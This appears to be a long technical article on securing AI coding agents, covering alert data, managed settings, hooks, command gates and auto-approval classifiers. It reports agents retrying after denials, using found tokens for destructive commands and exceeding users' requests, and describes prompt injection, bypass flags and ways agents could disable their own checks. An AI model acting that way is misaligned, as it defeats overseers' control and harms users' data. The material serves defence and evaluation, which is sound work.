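Sophos also runs a managed service in which its analysts investigate alerts for customers. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews 86 of these cases that carried a tag for AI involvement between July 2025 and June 2026. The reviewers confirmed 34 as adversarial. Another 25 involved benign AI developer tools that had triggered behavioural detections, and the remaining 27 only happened to contain an AI keyword.

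For every four real attacks in this group, analysts also investigated about three harmless developer tools. The ratio depends on which cases received the tag and would not hold for alerts in general, but it shows that analysts lose time to this confusion even after the first automated filtering.

Most of the attacks had little to do with agents. The reviewers added four cases that analysts had found by other means, which brought the total to 38. Of these, 30 involved fake AI software, such as a counterfeit Claude installer that delivered malware. Conventional detections worked well against the fake software because it still relied on malware.

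In another case, a poisoned version of LiteLLM, a software package for connecting programs to language models, ran on a customer's machine. In a separate case, a plugin called claude-mem fetched and ran code from a remote source. Sophos confirmed that the malicious packages had run but could not determine whether a person or an agent had installed them, so an investigator can't tell whether to look for a deceived user or for hidden instructions in something an agent read.

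Harmless agent activity also makes a good detection rule less informative. At a hypothetical company, a rule fires ten times a month, and nine of those alerts involve real intruders. If developers' agents add 30 harmless alerts, the rule still catches the same nine intrusions, but fewer than a quarter of its alerts now involve an intruder, and analysts may start to close them quickly. The Hacker News, reporting on the June data, says that browser decryption, downloads with system tools and writes to the startup folder can now come from a benign agent, a hijacked agent or one that an attacker runs.

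### Rules that should fire whoever acts

Behavioural rules still have some use against agents. Sophos argues that decrypting browser passwords or listing saved credentials is risky whether a person or an agent does it.

This argument is strong for injected commands. If hidden text on a web page told an agent to decrypt the user's saved passwords, the rule that stopped GStack could also stop the agent, without access to the page or the prompt. Ordinary antivirus software can likewise catch known malware that an agent has downloaded, no matter what led to the download.

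An organisation can also decide in advance whether to authorise some actions. Errico's specification includes a class of forbidden actions that the software always blocks, whatever the reason. For example, a company could forbid all coding agents from decrypting browser passwords. The block on GStack would then be correct even though the user wanted the browser session, and the user would have to log in another way. This rule is practical because most coding work doesn't require an agent to read saved passwords.

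The same approach would not work for renaming files or contacting a hosting provider, because developers need to do these things all the time. None of the commands that caused the losses at PocketOS and among the Gemini CLI and Cursor users decrypted browser passwords, wrote to the startup folder or downloaded a program with `certutil`, so rules based on what intruders usually do would probably not have stopped them.

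Exempting known agents from noisy rules can also help attackers. The Hacker News suggests limiting some execution rules based on the parent process, such as `claude.exe`, while keeping the credential rules in force. But commands from a hijacked Claude Code have the same parent process as its legitimate commands, so an attacker who controls what the agent reads benefits from the same exemptions.

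## Finding the agents and deciding what they may do

Before an organisation can write rules for its agents, it has to know which agents it has and which processes belong to them. It also needs to keep the rules where neither the developer nor the agent can edit them.

### Listing the agents

Developers often install agents themselves, as command-line programs, desktop applications or code editor extensions. They may add plug-ins, which extend what an agent does, and tool servers, which are programs that give an agent more tools, such as database access. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The list should cover all of these, because an add-on can give an approved agent abilities that nobody approved. In Sophos' data, the GStack add-on led Claude Code to decrypt browser data.

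Defender for Endpoint can compile much of this list automatically. For each agent, it shows the name, version and related process, the device and user, any MCP servers it has detected, and whether the agent approves its own actions. Self-approving agents are a good place to start, since nobody reads their commands before they run. The feature is in preview and raises no alerts, so somebody has to check the list. Its documentation covers only Windows, although Microsoft has also announced discovery on macOS.

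Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. If a developer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, the inventory has a single entry. But Claude Code also reads settings from the project folder, so it may have different permissions in each folder.

Another approach is to read the agents' configuration files, which can reveal an agent that is installed but not running, along with the tool servers it would use. *Agent and MCP inventory* describes a tool from the security company GitGuardian that does this. The files can also expose secrets, such as passwords and keys. GitGuardian reports finding 24,008 unique secrets in public MCP configuration files in 2025.

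An inventory can also grow too long to be useful. According to Techzine, CrowdStrike's sensor detects more than 1,800 different AI applications on its customers' devices. These include AI applications of every kind, so a security team would need to filter the list to find programs that run commands.

The next step is to identify each agent's processes. If an agent runs inside `node.exe` or `python.exe`, the team needs the arguments as well as the program name, because the arguments include the script's name. Once the team can recognise the agent's main process, it can treat everything below that process in the process tree as the agent's work. This is harder for an agent inside a code editor, because a shell that the agent starts and a shell that the developer opens in the editor's terminal can both descend from the editor.

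Finally, the team needs to know what each agent can reach. Microsoft supplies sample queries that link an agent to the users of its device, and those users to the resources they can access. Such a query could have revealed the risk to PocketOS only if the inventory had included both its hosting provider and the forgotten token.

Some agents will be unwanted. Microsoft (2026) lets customers in an early-access programme use Intune, its service for managing computers, to block the common ways of running the OpenClaw agent.

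### Settings that users and agents cannot change

An agent runs under the user's account, and its settings are usually files in that user's folders, so it can rewrite its own rules unless something prevents it.

Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes how an administrator can enforce a policy in Claude Code. The administrator puts a file named `managed-settings.json` in a system folder where ordinary accounts normally cannot write, such as `/etc/claude-code/` on Linux or `C:\Program Files\ClaudeCode\` on Windows. Claude Code gives this file priority over the user's and the project's settings. Lower-priority settings can override it in only a few cases, and only to make the policy stricter.

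Anthropic's short example forbids Claude Code to read `.env` and a folder of secrets, turns off the mode that bypasses permission checks, and makes it ignore permission rules from any other file. Without the last setting, developers could add rules that allow more commands.

The ban on bypass mode matters most. Anthropic says that in this mode Claude Code skips its permission prompts even for writes to `.git`, which holds a project's version history, and `.claude`, which holds the agent's configuration. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage. A separate setting, `disableAutoMode`, turns off auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. An organisation that wants a person to approve commands has to disable both modes.

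Other agents need their own settings. OpenAI's Codex has an administrator file called `requirements.toml`, according to PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*. The options for skipping checks also differ, as Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, found when turning off the prompts of four agents:

- Claude Code: `--dangerously-skip-permissions`
- Codex CLI: `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, which also removes the agent's sandbox
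- Gemini CLI: `--yolo`
- OpenCode: `--auto`

If an agent has no central setting to ban such an option, an EDR rule can at least look for it in the arguments of new processes.

The security product's own settings need the same protection. In Microsoft Defender, administrators use a PowerShell session with administrator rights to set agent protection to disabled, audit or block. Intune has no ready-made policy for this, so a company has to distribute the command as a script.

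A central policy can also fail without anyone noticing. Claude Code accepts managed settings from several ranked sources. By default, it uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most settings from the others. Suppose a company deploys a file that forbids reading `.env`, and another team later uses Anthropic's web console to set how long Claude Code keeps its logs. The console ranks higher, so the ban on reading `.env` stops applying. Claude Code gives no warning, but its `/status` command shows which source is in use. Administrators can also configure it to merge the sources.

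*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes further pitfalls. Claude Code will not start if the policy file contains malformed JSON. But if the developer's account lacks permission to read the file, and there is no other managed policy, Claude Code starts without a managed policy. A setting that restricts MCP servers to the managed list also has no effect if nobody supplies a list. The handbook's first edition printed a sample policy with that mistake.

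Managed settings also don't bind everyone. A developer with administrator rights can edit the settings file. Anthropic warns that even an ordinary user can write to `/etc/claude-code` in the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows. Settings fetched from Anthropic's server are even weaker, because Claude Code doesn't fetch them when a user connects it to another model provider. A company that relies on managed settings should regularly check them on the machines developers use.

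### From an intention to a rule

Most developers give an agent instructions in a rules file, a text file in the project folder with a name such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. The agent program passes the text to the model, which might not follow it. To enforce an instruction, somebody has to turn it into a rule that software can check.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much work this takes. It divides the rules files of 64 popular software projects into 2,116 statements. Of these, 64% were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent might do. The rest were descriptions, such as which programming language the project uses. It then sorts the 1,361 policies by what a program would have to observe to check them.

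| What the check needs | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or style of communication | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One operating-system event | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Several events, in order or linked by data | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

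The last three rows make up the 83% that the researchers call observable by the system. A tool watching processes could not necessarily enforce them all, because the largest group depends on what is written inside files. That leaves 45% that software could check from operating-system events.

Even these policies usually leave out details that a rule needs. Of the system-observable policies, 26.4% named all the relevant commands, paths and patterns. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". The remaining 9.4% depended on the current task, as in "Do not update dependencies without approval." A language model sorted the policies, and people checked a sample of 100 statements. Many of the policies concern ordinary development practice, so the percentages don't describe security rules in particular.

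Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined security rules in 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files and asked whether Claude Code already had a setting that could enforce each rule without extra code. A setting counted as a match only if it covered the same action, the same target, the condition that made the action wrong, and whoever had to approve it. An estimated 4.4% of the rules had a match by this strict standard, and looser readings gave estimates of up to about 16%. The search missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of complete files, so the estimate applies only to the kind of rule the search found.

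The figures of 83% and 4.4% measure different things. Zheng and colleagues asked what software could observe in principle, and Yan asked what one product could enforce with its existing settings. For example, a program can check the rule "Never commit secrets or tokens" by searching a file for secrets before the agent commits it. Claude Code's built-in permission rules can't do this because they match commands and paths and do not read the contents. They can enforce a rule against running `rails credentials` by blocking that exact command.

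Yan's four requirements are also a good checklist for writing rules. In the policy of running the full test suite before committing, for example, the action is `git commit` and the condition is that the tests have passed. For a project written in Go, Zheng and colleagues write this as a rule that stops `git commit` unless `go test` has finished successfully. Their ActPlane system can enforce such rules in the kernel. As printed, the rule does not require the tests to cover the whole project or to run after the last edit, so anyone who wants either requirement has to add it.

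Zheng and colleagues want the agent to fill in such details because it has already read the project and knows the current task. That is reasonable for a rule about tests, but for a security rule it would let an agent that is following an attacker's instructions help write its own restrictions. They therefore promise safety only for rules loaded before the agent starts, which the agent can't change.

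### A rules file against a gate

Dhuri compared the effects of a written rules file and an enforced gate when an agent reaches a forbidden action. The gate was a filter between the agent and a mock online service. It blocked and logged requests on a fixed list, without using a language model.

The experiment ran in October 2026 with Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, the last using a DeepSeek model. Their permission prompts were off, so that the prompts would not hide the effect of the file. The agents first did ordinary programming tasks in up to 20 small projects, and hidden tests checked their work. All except Gemini CLI then faced four kinds of temptation:

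- an approved address refused the request, but another, marked "do not use", would have worked
- the agent's token did not work, but a more powerful token and a destructive command were within reach
- something the agent had to read told it to send its token to another address
- a file recommended an invented software package that the task did not need

Each agent faced each temptation in five projects, once with no rules file, once with the rules file and once with a neutral file of similar length. This gave 15 runs per temptation for each version. The rules file had 278 words for the ordinary tasks, plus one relevant rule for each temptation.

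Agents tried to make forbidden requests in only 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five runs involved OpenCode, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service refused them in three.

These numbers cannot show whether the rules file made agents safer. Dhuri planned to run the versions with no file and with the rules file both with and without the gate, but a mistake in the script ran them only with the gate, except for the package temptation, which had no gate. Each version also had only 15 runs, below the minimum of 20 set in advance for a verdict. Dhuri therefore calls three attempts against two "a description, not a difference" and reports no verdict on any of the four temptations.

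One result does suggest that the rules file had some influence. It comes from the second temptation, which resembles the PocketOS case. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used the token it found, and the token reached the service. When the file included a rule against using credentials not given for the task, none of the tokens OpenCode found reached the service. But in one of the five runs with the rule, OpenCode did try to use an administrator's token for the destructive command, and the gate stopped it. It sent seven forbidden requests in that run, continuing after the first was blocked.

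The rules file had its clearest effect on the ordinary tasks, where Codex CLI passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The file required operations such as payments to use a key that prevents the same request from taking effect twice, and it also required agents to implement exactly what each task asked. Codex CLI added the key to operations even when the task had not mentioned it, and the hidden tests failed. Dhuri accepts that this was a defensible reading of a badly written line.

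The gate's record was perfect partly because Dhuri knew every forbidden request beforehand and put it on the list. A real team has to work out its own list. The Codex result is more informative, because four agents read the same sentences and one of them acted differently. A rules file is still worth having as guidance. Dhuri cites the study *ContextCov*, in which agents followed 67.0% of rules given only in the prompt and 88.3% when software outside the model also checked them.

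### A policy for one developer's laptop

In this example, a developer uses one coding agent on a Mac to work on a web shop. The project is in `~/work/shop`, and an outside provider hosts the live site. The following policy applies to the agent and every process it starts, so checking each rule requires the process tree as well as the information listed. If two rules match, the stricter one applies.

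| | What the agent tries to do | Action | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `.env`, `~/.ssh`, cloud keys or saved browser passwords | Deny | The full path of the file being opened |
| 2 | Delete project files that Git can restore, or listed build folders | Allow | The path the system will act on, and whether Git has the current version |
| 3 | Delete anything outside the project and the temporary folder | Deny | The path the system will act on |
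| 4 | Move or rename a file onto an existing one with `mv` | Ask | Whether the destination exists just before each move |
| 5 | Connect to an address that is not on the approved list | Deny | The destination of the connection |
| 6 | Send a request to the hosting provider's management service | Ask | The destination and, if visible, the request and the credential |
| 7 | Change `~/.zshrc`, login items or the scripts Git runs automatically | Deny | The path and whether the process is writing to it |
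| 8 | Change the agent's settings, plug-ins or tool servers, or start an agent with checks off | Deny | The path being written, or the arguments of the new process |

Rule 1 may break the project's tests, because tests often read `.env`. The developer can give the tests a separate file with credentials that work only on a test system. The rule also has to apply when a script opens the file, and Claude Code's permission rules alone don't guarantee that.

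The deletion rules use the path the system will act on because the text of a command can be misleading, as in the empty-folder case. Rule 3 would have refused that deletion because its actual target was the top of the drive. The developer would then have had to remove the old folder by hand. Deletions inside the project that rule 2 doesn't cover, such as deleting new files that Git has never stored, need the developer's approval.

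Rule 4 addresses the lost images and the Gemini CLI case. In each, the rule would have allowed the first move and triggered a question at the second. It applies only to `mv` because many programs save a file by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one.

For rule 5, the approved list would include the package index, the company's Git server and the model provider. Yan notes that a list of allowed domains in Claude Code's sandbox blocks nothing unless the administrator also turns on a strict setting. Even an enforced list cannot stop an agent from sending a secret to an attacker's account on an approved service.

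Rule 6 exists because an approved address can still receive a destructive request, as Railway did from the PocketOS agent. The connection is encrypted, so the destination alone does not show whether the request reads a log or deletes a volume. Only the developer knows whether the request was part of the task, so the question to them should include as much of the request as the software can obtain.

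Rules 7 and 8 need the least interpretation because most of the files they cover have fixed locations. They will sometimes block a change the developer wanted, such as adding a new tool server. Developers can make that change themselves, outside the agent, if the central settings permit it.

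## Intercepting a command before it runs

Checking a policy before a command starts requires the agent program to wait for a decision. Many agents can do this through hooks.

### How a hook works

A hook setting specifies an event in the agent's loop, such as "before a tool call", and an outside program to run when the event occurs. Suppose the model requests `npm test`. Before passing the command to the shell, the agent program starts the outside program and gives it the tool's name and the command. The outside program can then act as a command gate, the component that decides whether to allow a command, deny it or ask a person. The agent program runs the hook regardless of what the model has read, so the model can't skip it just because a web page contains a hidden instruction to do so.

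*Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* shows the settings that connect GitHub Copilot CLI to Microsoft Defender on one Windows machine. They cover five events: when a session starts, when a new prompt arrives, before a tool call, after a tool call, and when the agent stops. Each event runs the same short PowerShell command, which looks up Defender's folder and starts `DefenderAgentScan.exe` if it is there. The time limit is 12 seconds. Microsoft says the checks add minimal delay but gives no measurements.

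If the scanner is missing, the PowerShell command ends without checking anything. The settings also don't specify what Copilot should do when the 12 seconds run out. Administrators should test both situations, because an agent that continues without the scanner's answer runs the command unchecked.

### The `.env` theft at three points

Microsoft says Defender inspects an agent's work at three points: the user's prompt, the tool call before it runs, and the tool's response. In the documentation example, the first two checks cover the developer's question and the request to fetch the page, neither of which contains a suspicious instruction. The prompt check matters more when a user pastes in text from a stranger.

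The third check covers the page's text. Defender detects the hidden instruction and blocks the agent before it can comply. The agent has already fetched the page, but the passwords haven't left the laptop.

If Defender missed the hidden text, it could still catch the model's next request, such as a `curl` command that uploads the file, because that request would also go through the second check. By then, the only evidence would be the command itself, with its file name and destination. A check on a tool's response can only prevent the agent's later actions, so checking the response to `curl` would be too late to stop the upload.

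When Defender blocks an action, it notifies the user in Windows and in the agent's window. Microsoft says the message in the agent's terminal explains what Defender blocked and why, and confirms that the action did not run. In audit mode, the theft in the example could succeed. A third mode, disabled, turns off the inspection.

Microsoft's documentation also mentions "dangerous actions", but the scans it describes look for prompt injection, so Defender might well have allowed the command that wiped the C: drive.

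### Which agents Defender covers

The preview began on 2 June 2026 with Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, and initially required test versions of Defender's updates. In July, Microsoft dropped that requirement for agents with hooks, according to Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes vendors' announcements. In November, Microsoft's *defender news* announced that the protection was generally available on Windows. It put an asterisk after "generally available", so customers may want to check which conditions apply.

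The list of agents has also grown. *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, a practitioner's guide on jeffreyappel.nl that still describes the feature as a preview, groups them by method.

| How Defender inspects the agent | Agents |
|---|---|
| Hooks | Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI, the GitHub Copilot app, Claude Desktop in Code mode, and the GitHub Copilot and Claude Code extensions for VS Code |
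| Network traffic | OpenClaw, Ollama Desktop, ChatGPT Classic, and ChatGPT Desktop in Chat mode |

The July release note adds OpenAI's Codex CLI to the first group, but the guide leaves it out. A company that uses Codex should check Microsoft's current list and then test the protection on its own machines.

Defender uses network inspection for agents that don't offer suitable hooks. It looks for prompt injection in the traffic between the agent program and the service that runs the model. Network inspection doesn't work with agents that use certificate pinning, because they accept only particular security certificates and reject a connection that Defender has opened for inspection. It also doesn't support HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol.

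There is little evidence that Defender's protection works. The guide shows Defender blocking a test prompt that tells the agent to become "Alpha" and ignore its safety guidelines. The prompt also contains a long identifier, which may be there to help Defender recognise the test. A block therefore shows that the hook is connected, but is little evidence of how Defender would handle a new attack. One reader commented that the test prompt produced no alert even though everything was switched on. *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* examined the running components but did not attempt an attack.

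### Sage

Sage is an open-source tool that also uses hooks but looks for a wider range of problems. Gen Digital, which makes the Norton and Avast security products, released it for Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. Gen Digital's *Introducing Sage* (2026) says the first version has over 200 detection rules and is not a full antivirus product.

When an agent requests a tool call, Sage extracts any web addresses, commands, file paths and package names from the request. It then checks them in three ways, as Gen Digital's *Sage* explains:

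- Address reputation: a cloud service looks for addresses known for malware, phishing or scams.
- Local rules: Sage looks for risky patterns, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately, an attempt to read SSH keys, or `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on a Linux or macOS machine.
- Package checks: Sage verifies that a package exists in the public registry, and looks for names that imitate popular packages and for packages that are suspiciously new.

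Sage combines the results into a decision to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. Users can choose from three sensitivity levels.

In the `.env` example, the attacker's address might be too new to have a bad reputation. But Sage also has local rules against exposing `.env` files, so it could still stop the `curl` command without recognising the hidden text. According to *Gen Sage*, Gen Digital's listing for the OpenClaw plug-in, Sage now also uses rules and a trained model to find injected instructions in fetched content.

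The package checks address one kind of hallucinated command. Gen Digital notes that agents sometimes try to install packages whose names they have invented. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails anyway. The greater danger is that an attacker registers a name that models often invent and publishes malware under it. Checking that the package exists would not catch this, and only the package's age, the similarity of its name to another package's, or a known malicious file might reveal the malware.

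Sage would probably not have prevented the losses in the Gemini CLI case, which involved no dangerous address, package or secret.

Gen Digital says that commands, file contents and source code stay on the user's machine, and that Sage sends only web addresses and package hashes to its reputation services. Help Net Security's *Open-source tool Sage puts a security layer between AI agents* reports that Sage sends hashes of the addresses instead. Companies should check which is correct for their version, since a web address can contain a password or token. They can also turn off both services and rely on the local rules.

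If Sage fails, it allows the action. Gen Digital chose this design, known as failing open, so that a fault in Sage would never interrupt a developer's work. But an attacker who finds an input that crashes Sage can get a command past it. Failing closed, which blocks the action when Sage fails, would prevent that, but one faulty update could stop every agent in the company. A company could fail closed only for the riskiest actions, such as reading stored passwords.

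### Deny by default

Defender and Sage look for signs of harm and allow whatever shows none. With application control, an administrator instead approves the programs that may run on the company's computers, and the software blocks all others. This is effective against new malware because the software blocks any unapproved program, even one not yet known to be harmful.

Ordinary application control does much less to restrict agents, because a developer's approved programs usually include `curl`, PowerShell and Python, which the agent can also start.

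In November 2026, the security company Airlock Digital extended its application control to agents with a feature called Agentic Control. According to Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint*, the feature checks each action that agents such as Codex and Claude request on an endpoint against the customer's policy before the action runs. A company could presumably let its developers use `certutil` but block their agents from using it.

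This approach can stop an injected command without detecting the injection. If the policy doesn't allow agents to upload files with `curl`, the `.env` theft fails however the attacker worded the hidden text.

But somebody has to decide in advance what agents may do, and agents often put together commands nobody expected. A short list of permitted actions will interrupt a lot of legitimate work, while a long one may permit the commands that cause the damage. The agent at PocketOS used `curl` and the agent in the Gemini CLI case moved files, so a policy that always allowed both would have prevented neither loss. Help Net Security does not describe how finely Airlock's policies can distinguish between uses of the same program.

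Airlock also keeps a central record of agents' sessions, commands and policy decisions. Administrators can use the record to find denials that blocked legitimate work and adjust the policy.

Help Net Security's article repeats Airlock's claims and quotes two Airlock executives, but contains no test results. No independent tester appears to have published detection or false-positive rates for Agentic Control, Sage or Defender's agent protection. Readers can use the published descriptions to compare how the products work, but not how well they stop harmful commands.

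### After a denial

Agents sometimes persist after a denial, as Codex did with its downloads in Sophos' data and OpenCode did in Dhuri's experiment. These cases don't show how often this happens.

Trying again is often harmless, and an approved way to download Python would have given Codex's user what they wanted. But it is also risky, because the agent may next try a method that the rules do not cover.

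Airlock's Agentic Steering feature returns the policy decision to the agent, and an administrator can add a reason or suggest a permitted alternative. In the Codex case, an administrator could have used it to tell the agent that company policy forbids downloads with `certutil` and that Python is available from the company's software catalogue. An agent that receives only "access denied" has to guess whether the problem was the program, the web address or the save location. Codex's second attempt, with a different output path, is consistent with such a guess.

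Airlock claims that steering gets the agent "to the right outcome on the first retry", but it has published no data to support this. It also says that simply blocking an agent can lead to riskier behaviour. The Sophos and Dhuri cases make that plausible, but neither includes a comparison of bare and explained refusals. A useful test would be to give agents the same tasks with each kind of refusal and count the tasks they finish and the further forbidden actions they attempt.

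An explanation is more likely to help with an agent's own mistake than with an injected command. If an agent mistakenly tries to delete a folder outside the project, a message naming the correct folder may be all it needs. But an agent following an attacker's instructions may use the explanation to find a way around the rule. Naming an approved alternative is therefore safer than describing exactly which patterns the gate looks for.

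If Defender misses injected instructions hidden in a web page but a later check blocks the resulting `curl` command, the instructions may still be in the conversation, and the model can try to follow them in another way at the next step. Starting a new session without the suspect page removes them from the conversation, but any files or notes the agent has written also need checking.

### What a hook can miss

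A hook works only if the agent program offers one and runs it. Network inspection extends Defender's coverage to some other agents, but many are still not covered. A supported agent could also start an unsupported one from the shell. The hook would receive the command that started the second agent, but not necessarily anything that agent did afterwards.

Hooks also don't cover what a script does once it is running. Sage can inspect a script's text when the agent writes it with its file-editing tool, but not any code that the script downloads later. An approved package can also run its own code during installation. Limits enforced by the operating system suit these cases better because they apply to the running processes.

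The settings that connect the hook need protection too. *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* found Defender's hook settings in a part of the Windows registry reserved for machine-wide policies, which ordinary users normally can't change. Defender's tamper protection also guards the setting that turns the agent protection on or off. Companies can now turn on the hooks with a ready-made Intune profile from Microsoft instead of distributing a script, but network inspection still requires a script.

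Defender stores its Claude Code hooks in a registry key that holds Claude Code policy. By default, Claude Code takes most managed settings from only its highest-ranked source, so if a company also sets policy through Anthropic's console or a settings file, one policy might override the other. Administrators should confirm that both the hooks and the company's own rules are active.

Sage is easier to disable. The OpenClaw version reads its settings from `~/.sage/config.json`, in the user's home folder, and one line in that file turns the local rules on or off. An agent running under the user's account can normally edit the file. Sage has rules to flag attempts to disable it, but a script that the agent has launched could change the file without making another tool call. A company that relies on Sage should prevent the agent and all its child processes from writing to `~/.sage`.

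## Judging whether a command should run

A hook can hold a command back while a command gate decides what to do with it. The gate can compare the command with fixed lists, break it into parts and score them, put it to a language model, or ask the user. Two figures help to compare these methods. The detection rate is the share of harmful commands a method catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless commands it wrongly flags.

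### Fixed lists

An allow list names commands that may run without further checks, and a deny list names commands that may not run. Comparing a command with a list takes a fraction of a millisecond, and anyone can work out afterwards why the gate allowed or blocked it. Lists work well for commands that can be judged by name alone, such as `ls`, which only prints the contents of a folder, and `mkfs`, which formats a disk and is needed for hardly any coding task.

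Many of the commands developers use most are harder to list. `python`, for example, can run a project's tests or delete its files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically. It puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules that allow any command to an interpreter such as Python or Node at another 43%. Anthropic considers these two kinds of rule much the same in practice.

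A deny list misses dangerous commands that nobody thought to include. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 text patterns meant to catch destructive commands and data theft on 220 dangerous and 329 harmless shell commands. The patterns flagged none of the harmless commands but caught only 17% of the dangerous ones.

### Asking the user

Users know what they asked the agent to do, so they can in principle catch a command that looks ordinary but isn't what they wanted. In practice, Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This high rate is partly justified because most prompts concern harmless commands, but Anthropic suspects that many users approve prompts without reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or just because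 they have more opinions about plans than about single commands.

To measure the problem, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

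The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had little effect on them. A developer with access to a live database has more reason to read the prompt. But the drop during a session suggests that a company should keep prompts rare. Partly for this reason, the laptop policy described earlier prompts the developer about only a few kinds of action, such as requests to the hosting provider.

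### Automatic approval

The classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode is a language model. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in this mode unless the user or an administrator has set a different default. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions. It doesn't check tools that only read or search files, or commands that match one of the user's narrow allow rules. Auto mode sets aside broader rules, such as one that allows every `python` command, because those would let through the commands that can do the most damage. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the classifier because developers can review them through version control.

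The classifier first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reasons through the same material step by step before giving a final answer. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower one seldom runs. The default settings include more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage and searching for usable passwords.

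The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could argue for a bad command, or the tools' output, which could contain text planted on a web page. A separate scan checks that output for injections and can add a warning to the agent's input. In the documentation example, the classifier would receive the developer's question and a `curl` command that posts `.env` to an unknown address. Anthropic argues that such a command clearly conflicts with the request, whatever prompted it.

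This design is less suited to catching some hallucinated commands. In the Gemini CLI case, the classifier would have received the `mkdir` command and the move commands that followed, but not the output showing that `mkdir` had failed.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. It blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, so adding the slower check reduces interruptions but also lowers detection.

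In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user had asked Claude to clean up a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. The classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the code's history on the server. Anthropic says it hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It also says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

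If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limits the kind of persistence that Codex and OpenCode showed in earlier examples.

### Better and worse results for auto mode

Anthropic also ran auto mode on the dangerous commands from its study of paid testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The published results don't include how many harmless commands auto mode or the testers refused in that study.

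Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. The agent took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode. But even with permission checks off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models. The classifier had almost nothing to stop, so the test is better evidence about the models than about auto mode. The developer and blogger Willison (2026), who had predicted a disaster involving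 coding agents that year, wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted "more independent confirmation".

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), an independent evaluation, was much less favourable. It stress-tested auto mode on 128 requests. According to besthub.dev's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the requests came from four routine jobs: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing stored build files. The researchers varied how precisely each request named its target, how much the action could affect, and how risky the surroundings were. Claude carried out 253 actions, and a second model, with human verification, judged which of them auto mode should have blocked.

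Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate ones (19.8%). According to besthub.dev, 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, which missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones it received. These percentages imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier and 64 got past it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a later comparison of approval methods, tested a version of Claude Code that still had the exemption for work inside the project folder.

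The gap between Anthropic's 17% and this 81% probably comes mostly from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues included deliberately vague requests, while Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that an employee had refused or that somebody flagged afterwards. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April, for instance by giving it the state of the Git repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. In both sets of results, the classifier had difficulty with requests that only partly covered what the agent did, but neither figure is a miss rate for ordinary use.

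### Parsing and scoring a command

Liu and colleagues designed CARE, a gate that parses each command, scores it with fixed rules, and consults a language model only when the score is inconclusive. It works on Linux with Bash and similar shells. It receives the command and a few facts needed to interpret file paths, such as the location of the project folder, but not the user's request or the conversation.

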